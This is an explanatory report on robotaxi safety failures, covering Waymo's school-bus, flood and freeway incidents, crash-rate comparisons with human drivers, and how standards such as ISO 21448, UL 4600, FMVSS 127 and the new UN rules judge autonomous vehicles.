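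Austin's school district had meanwhile found more cases. Its bus drivers had not reported any, but the Atlanta incident prompted the district to review its bus-camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. The two counts may differ because some of the 19 led to no citation or happened before the faulty release. Some may also have had a different cause.

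The district wrote that five of the violations happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (KSL, *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*). The update took 12 days to reach every car, so the cars in some of those five cases may still have had the old version. On 24 November, the federal investigation's office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and whether it would keep its cars off the road at school times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In mid-January the district was still making that request.

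By then it had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). If the five additional cases were all new, the rate was about one a week while schools were open, down from about 1.5 a week before 20 November. A drop this small could be due to chance, and a fair comparison would also need the number of buses the cars met in each period.

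The incidents that are described in most detail point to several different failures.

| Incident | What the car did | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | stopped, then drove around the bus | moved off too soon |
| Austin, November 2025 | stopped for a student, then accelerated before the student had left the road | moved off too soon |
| Austin, December 2025 | passed the bus, then stopped briefly | detected the bus or its signals late, or decided late |
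| Austin, 12 January 2026 | stopped, asked a remote assistant about the signals, and drove on after a wrong answer | did not settle whether the signals were active, and the assistant got it wrong |

The November case comes from NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The car stopped, so it evidently detected the student. The December case comes from WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). It is the best candidate for a perception failure, but a video from the bus cannot show when the car's software detected anything. The same is true of other clips in which, according to FOX 7 Austin, cars kept accelerating past buses.

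NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a clearer, though preliminary, account of the January case. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant replied "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The November update, which stopped cars from moving off in an attempt to avoid blocking a bus, could not have prevented this.

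In December 2025, Waymo tested its software on school buses at the Austin district, according to a photo caption in Ekbatani's article. This is presumably the session that Koopman, citing Wired, describes as an unsuccessful attempt to help train the cars. Recordings of buses with their lights flashing and arms extended could help a detector that reports the signals late or with too little confidence. They would do little to correct a planner that drives off after the signals are detected, or to prevent a remote assistant's mistake. The violation in January therefore shows that fixing one cause was not enough to stop the violations, though the detector may still have improved from the session.

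### Floods and freeways

In May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because some had driven onto flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars may slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, so the car also has to judge how deep the water is. A camera records only the water's surface, and the road beneath may be hidden. The report gives no measurements of how well the cars judged depth.

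Later that month, Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handled construction zones and floods, and stopped operating in Atlanta after a car stalled in flood water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 units of its driving system under a federal notice titled *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (NHTSA, 2026).

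Freeway rides resumed, but on 5 November three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. The department cited "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It said similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. Waymo said its cars had caused no injuries or collisions in the recent construction-zone encounters.

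Neither statement gives a technical cause, so it is unclear whether perception was involved. The cars might have failed to detect the cones, detected them but misjudged which side was closed, or relied on a map that did not show the closure. The log would show whether the cars' list of objects included the cones, and at what positions.

The incident with the patrol vehicles looks more like a failure to understand the scene. A car that steers around vehicles has probably detected them, but it also has to work out that officers driving slowly across the lanes want everyone to stay behind them. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars can identify everything on the road but often miss the context, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). That is an outsider's opinion, and it fits the second incident better than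 the first.

Kelety does not report whether the three cars had the software from the June recall. If they did, the repair failed in the situation it was meant for. The three cars also entered the same zone, ran similar software and met the same cones, so their failures were not fully independent.

### Fewer crashes on average

These failures come from a fleet that crashes less often than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares crashes from 2021 to 2024 in four cities. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in that time, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places.

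| Comparison | Waymo's rate per mile, relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving no other vehicle | 85% lower |

The result for Austin comes from a small sample, and the study period ended before the school-bus violations.

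The two sets of crashes were hard to compare because, until a rule change in 2025, self-driving companies had to report even a scraped underside, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and reports in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. They then read the description of each remaining crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, about 22 per cent met this standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

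Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles is about 1.3 per million, so a 68 per cent reduction implies a human rate of about 4. Allowing for chance alone, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 59 to 75 per cent. Waymo would therefore still have a large advantage if the researchers had misjudged a few crashes. Systematic differences are harder to rule out. The study, *Rise of the machines*, uses regional totals for human driving, which may include roads and weather that Waymo's cars avoided. This could favour either side, depending on the conditions.

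According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo claims 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers over 170 million miles. That is a larger reduction than 81 per cent, which means about five times fewer. The periods, mileage and methods differ, so one figure does not refute the other. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The 170 million miles are also fewer than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to support a claim about deaths, and Waymo changed its software many times over that distance.

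### How a safer fleet can keep failing in one place

A fleet can have a low crash rate even if one kind of scene is very dangerous for it, just as a detector can have high average accuracy and still make errors in unfamiliar conditions. The rates for ordinary driving below are close to those from IIHS's study, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Fleet crashes per million miles |
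|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99.99% | 4.0 | 1.28 |
| Near stopped school buses | 0.01% | 4.0 | 400 |
| All driving | 100% | 4.0 | 1.32 |

This fleet is a hundred times as dangerous as human drivers near school buses, but its overall crash rate is 67 per cent lower than theirs. At two million miles a week, it would crash near a stopped school bus about once every three months.

The real violations had even less effect on the average, since none of them caused a crash. A car that passes a stop arm while a child is on the pavement adds nothing to the crash rate, and neither does a car that stops hard for a poster if nobody hits it. A dented bumper and a serious injury also count equally in crash totals, unless the researcher separates them as IIHS did. To find a weakness in one kind of scene, a developer has to count violations and near misses there and divide by the number of such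 scenes, not by the fleet's total miles.

Human drivers are a poor standard for judging how autonomous vehicles behave around school buses. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no rates, so Waymo's cars may have passed them more or less often than the average driver.

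Human drivers' mistakes, by contrast, are mostly separate. A driver who passes a school bus in Austin does not make a driver in Atlanta more likely to do so. Waymo stated on its form that all 3,067 of its cars had the defect, and any of them could repeat the error until the update arrived. The same uniformity makes the cars faster to correct than human drivers. Waymo changed the whole fleet's behaviour in less than two weeks. This is an advantage only if the repair works, and the school-bus and construction-zone cases both cast doubt on that.

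### Who gets to call it an edge case

According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September school-bus incident an "edge case" for a robotaxi. She also said that freeways have different edge cases. She argues that the technology is imperfect but safer than human drivers, and IIHS's figures support the claim that it is safer.

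In a letter to developers of driverless cars dated 8 July 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA (2026), reported a pattern of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme" edge cases and called the failure to handle them a functional insufficiency. He told the companies to fix the problem and announced meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. On 30 July the agency announced a wider package that includes work on a first national performance standard, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

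Morrison used the term in its older sense, for something rare on the road. By that definition he is right, because any car that drives in a city every day will meet fire engines. By Koopman's newer definition, an emergency scene could still be an edge case for a particular car if its training data contained too few such scenes. That would explain the failure but not excuse it, because a developer can collect more data on a common scene. The letter does not distinguish cars that failed to detect a flare from cars that detected it and drove on, and these two failures need different fixes.

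The school-bus incident Mawakana was describing fits neither definition well. One district recorded 19 violations in about three months, so the situation was not rare. Waymo's recall report attributes the behaviour to a software change that made a working feature misfire, and does not mention any shortage of school buses in the training data.

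## Safety cases and vehicle rules

NHTSA's administrator used a term from ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, when he described cars that mishandle emergency scenes as having a "functional insufficiency". The standard covers dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. The printed actor is a typical case, because the car brakes for him even though no sensor has broken and no program has crashed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software.

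### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they can lead to harm.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | a plain bus in the next lane | the actor on the bus, after the first report |
| Unknown | an unusual paint pattern that the detector happens to ignore | the actor on the bus, before the first report |

Whether a problem counts as "known" depends on the developer. A magazine published Cognata's picture of cyclists on a van in 2017, but the problem stayed unknown to any company whose engineers had not read about it or found it themselves.

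The printed actor belongs in the bottom right of the table until a car has stopped for it and an engineer has found out why. It then moves up to "known", and the engineers have to identify the harm, the insufficiency and the triggering condition, which is the feature of the scene that sets off the error. Here the harm is a rear-end crash. The insufficiency might be a fusion rule that accepts the camera's pedestrian detection whenever the lidar detects something solid in the same place. The triggering condition is a life-size figure seen close by in good light. The engineers might change the rule so that it checks for depth, then test the car on bus adverts and on real people standing in front of them. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario moves to the top left.

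The repair can also create a new unknown hazard. For example, the depth check might reject a person leaning flat against a poster. So the developer has to repeat the analysis after each change.

Nobody can count the scenarios in the unknown and hazardous group, and ISO 21448 does not set a number of miles or tests that would prove it small. The developer has to choose an acceptance criterion, which is the highest tolerable risk, derive a testing target from it and justify both. The standard's guidance includes a formula for this:

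A = R × P_E × P_C × P_S

Here A is the accepted rate of harm and R is the rate of the dangerous behaviour. The other three terms are the chance that someone is exposed to it, the chance that they cannot avoid a crash, and the chance that the crash hurts them. Suppose a developer accepts one injury per billion miles from braking for pictures. Suppose also that another car is close behind in 20 per cent of such stops, that its driver fails to stop in 5 per cent of those cases, and that 10 per cent of the resulting crashes injure someone. The product of the three chances is 0.001, so the car may brake hard for a picture once per million miles. Showing this takes 3 million miles, by the mileage calculation for failure-free driving.

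The accuracy of the result depends on the three guesses. If the driver behind fails to stop in 10 per cent of cases instead of 5, the target doubles to 6 million miles. Besides long drives, developers can use evidence from randomised simulation, vehicles already in service and experts who search for triggering conditions.

### Building a safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for fully autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, sets out how to combine such evidence in a safety case. The developer starts by claiming that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, then divides that claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The developer must also give an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Koopman led the drafting of the standard, so he is not a neutral judge of this method.

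UL 4600 lists topics and common mistakes that a safety case has to address, but it sets no pass marks. An independent assessor checks whether the case is complete and its reasoning is sound. The developer also has to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken once the cars are in service that would show if a particular claim is false.

A short safety case for "the car does not brake hard for depictions" starts by making the claim measurable. The claim could be that, on the streets where the company operates, the car brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared for a depiction less than once per million miles, and still stops for real people. The evidence below is invented.

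| Narrower claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drives past pictures of people on buses | lidar points on a print lie in one plane, and the software checks for this | 59 track runs past a life-size photograph on a parked bus, with no hard braking | the runs used one bus in dry weather |
| It stops for people in front of such pictures | a body stands out from the panel behind it | 59 track runs with a dummy in front of the photograph, all of which ended in a stop | someone leaning against the bus stands out less |
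| It copes with depictions nobody has listed | the check depends on flatness, not on what the picture shows | tests on vans and shop windows left out of training, and 3 million road miles without a hard stop for a depiction | a stop sign on a T-shirt is flat, but so is a real one |
| It slows gently when in doubt | gentle braking gives the sensors more time and keeps a stop possible | simulated approaches at many speeds and distances | a figure that first appears at close range leaves no time |

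The evidence in the first row is too weak for the overall claim. If the car passes 100 such pictures per million miles, it can brake hard for at most one of them and still meet the claim. The 59 faultless runs show only that it brakes hard for fewer than 5 per cent, which could still mean about five hard stops. To show a rate below 1 per cent, the developer would need 299 faultless runs. The road driving in the third row provides the missing evidence, since 3 million miles would include about 300 pictures, but only if the same software drove the whole distance.

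Three measurements in service could overturn the case:

1. **Hard stops for depictions.** In a fleet that drives a million miles a week, four or more in one week would be strong evidence against the claim. If the true rate were exactly one per million miles, this would happen in about 2 per cent of weeks, or roughly once a year. The company should therefore investigate the first such week and withdraw the claim if there is a second soon after.
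2. **Real people rejected as pictures.** A single one near the car's path should overturn the second claim.
3. **The number of pictures.** If the cars pass 300 per million miles instead of 100, the road evidence no longer matches the streets.

The first measurement requires someone to watch the recording of every hard stop for a reported pedestrian, because the car logs a printed figure as a person. The second is harder, since a car that wrongly rejects a person may drive past without logging anything unusual. Reviewers would also have to check the figures the car rejected.

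A safety case for the whole car needs many claims like this one and a definition of "acceptably safe". Companies often rely on having fewer crashes than human drivers. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that this is only one of several conditions. He imagines self-driving cars reducing American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with all 10,000 being children hit on school crossings by speeding cars that ran a red light. He expects the public would reject this and thinks they would be right to.

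His other conditions include driving as defensively as a competent professional, obeying road rules unless there is a good reason not to, and not shifting risk onto an identifiable group. A very good result on one condition cannot make up for failing another. The condition about shifting risk matters for depictions because a car that more readily dismisses figures as pictures protects the driver behind but may endanger people standing near adverts.

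Every condition needs its own limit and evidence, which could delay a fleet that would save lives overall. Koopman responds that each limit should require the car to be reasonably good, not perfect. That reduces the delay but does not remove it, especially for conditions that concern rare events.

### Tests fixed in advance

The American standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, takes the opposite approach and specifies the tests. It applies to light vehicles, including ordinary cars with human drivers. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the official online text, contains two tests for false activation:

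1. **Steel trench plate.** The car drives over a steel plate lying flat on the road, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that covers roadworks.
2. **Pass-through.** The car drives between two stationary dummy cars placed 4.5 metres apart.

Both tests take place in daylight at 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking. The car fails if its automatic system adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration to the driver's braking. A car can therefore pass despite a brief or gentle false activation.

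The plate mainly challenges radar, because steel returns a strong echo. The pass-through test is closer to the bus advert because the car must ignore something beside its path, but the dummy cars carry no pictures of people. The test conditions would also exclude an advert on a bus in the next lane, because no vehicle or stationary object other than the specified props may be within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path.

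The pedestrian tests also limit how a developer can solve the problem. In one, an adult dummy stands in the car's path with its back to the car and its legs still, and the car must avoid it at any speed between 10 and 55 km/h. A car that ignored every figure with still legs would reject the printed actor but fail this test.

The standard's deadline is uncertain. As of August 2026, the text required most manufacturers to comply from 1 September 2029. On 24 November, NHTSA announced a move to 2031 in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the headline, the extension is a proposal, open to comment for 60 days after publication. NHTSA says 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic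 Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, had already described automakers as in limbo because of litigation and a regulatory freeze.

A common objection to fixed tests is that manufacturers design for them and neglect everything else. NHTSA (2024) gave some evidence for this in the explanation it published with the final rule. It wrote that manufacturers mainly limit false positives by weakening the braking system at higher speeds, in line with a UN regulation on emergency braking. That regulation requires cars to avoid contact only up to about 40 km/h. Kidd and Spivey raised the same concern about dummies when they warned about narrow design after their tests with reflective clothing.

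Testing over a range of conditions makes it harder to tune a car to the test. Under FMVSS 127, the tester can choose any speed between 10 and 60 km/h for an adult crossing the road, so tuning the car for one speed does not help. Honda suggested testing only the hardest cases, but NHTSA refused because cars had sometimes avoided a target at a higher speed and hit it at a lower one. Ranges help only with the factors a standard includes, not with omitted ones such as rain, fog and adverts. The NTSB asked for tests that include unusual vehicle shapes and configurations found on real roads.

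Manufacturers also objected that harder tests would cause more needless braking. Porsche and Volkswagen raised this concern about the higher speeds in particular. In reply, NHTSA pointed to a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid that avoided every collision with stopped and slower-moving targets. When the target braked hard from 80 km/h, the Corolla avoided contact in two of five runs and hit it at about 5 km/h or less in the other three. These results are good evidence that the tests are achievable, but they do not answer the manufacturers' concern because they do not measure how often the Corolla brakes needlessly in traffic. NHTSA's November proposal requests data on how often needless braking occurs.

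The United States has no performance standard for self-driving as a whole. NHTSA announced the first one in July, and a consortium called A2SCEND, run with a branch of SAE International, will receive $5 million over three years to collect data and speed up the drafting, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The consortium's work could continue until about 2029. A Streetsblog opinion article from 2 November still described the standards as in development and argued that they should test how a car responds when a police officer or construction worker overrides the usual rules.

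American law favours fixed tests because it requires federal vehicle standards to be objective. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA has to be able to buy a car, repeat a test and get a result that nobody can reasonably dispute. An assessor's opinion of a safety case does not easily meet that requirement. NHTSA has withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have used independent assessments of companies' safety cases, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*.

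### Rules that demand an argument

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185, covering cars, buses, goods vehicles and some smaller vehicles. UN regulations usually enter into force six or seven months after adoption, so this one would do so around the start of 2027. In countries that apply UN regulations, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.

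The forum adopted a companion Global Technical Regulation in the same week. The proposal for it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to write a safety case. They must also have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks, and monitor and report on their vehicles after launch. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts this with a rule that sets a single performance figure.

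Under these rules, an assessor who has read about the bus advert can ask how the car handles it, but a tester applying FMVSS 127 cannot include it. The car can still win approval under these rules if neither the manufacturer nor the assessor thinks of depictions. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules are a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

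The British government published a draft statement of safety principles on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The draft has no legal force until ministers have laid a final version before Parliament. The government's announcement, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), says self-driving vehicles must be safer than the average human driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter test, requiring principles that make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. It is stricter because the average includes people who drive drunk or half asleep.

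Neither comparison sets a limit on how often a car may stop for a poster. A developer would have to derive that limit, as in the calculation based on injuries, and persuade the authority to accept it. Two developers could reach different limits for the same streets.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and usually knows far more about the car than the assessor. A developer can leave out bad results, and an assessor may not know enough to notice. Both problems have occurred in other fields. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. It also found that the independent adviser had not done its job properly.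 Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and a robotaxi company with a good crash record could make the same mistake.

Self-driving car companies have not always been candid either. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators about the crash in which one of its robotaxis dragged a woman. Companies also withheld from Senator Markey how often their cars request remote help. An assessor would need that figure to judge any claim about recognising unfamiliar scenes.

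Supporters of safety cases can reply that the argument can be checked against measurements in service. If a developer promises fewer than one hard stop per million miles, the authority can compare that figure with the fleet's records. The British Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. These are good safeguards against deliberate concealment, provided the authority can inspect the raw records. They help less with a danger that neither the developer nor the assessor has thought of, because nobody will have chosen a way to measure it.

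The authority also has to be able to compare companies. Britain already allows pilot taxi services under separate permit rules, in force since 15 May 2026, which require periodic reassessment. In the University of Warwick's *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy there, welcomes the reassessments but warns that without a standard format for the information, the evidence will be inconsistent between operators. For example, if one company counts a hard stop from 3 metres per second squared and another from 5, the second will report fewer hard stops for posters even if its cars brake the same way.
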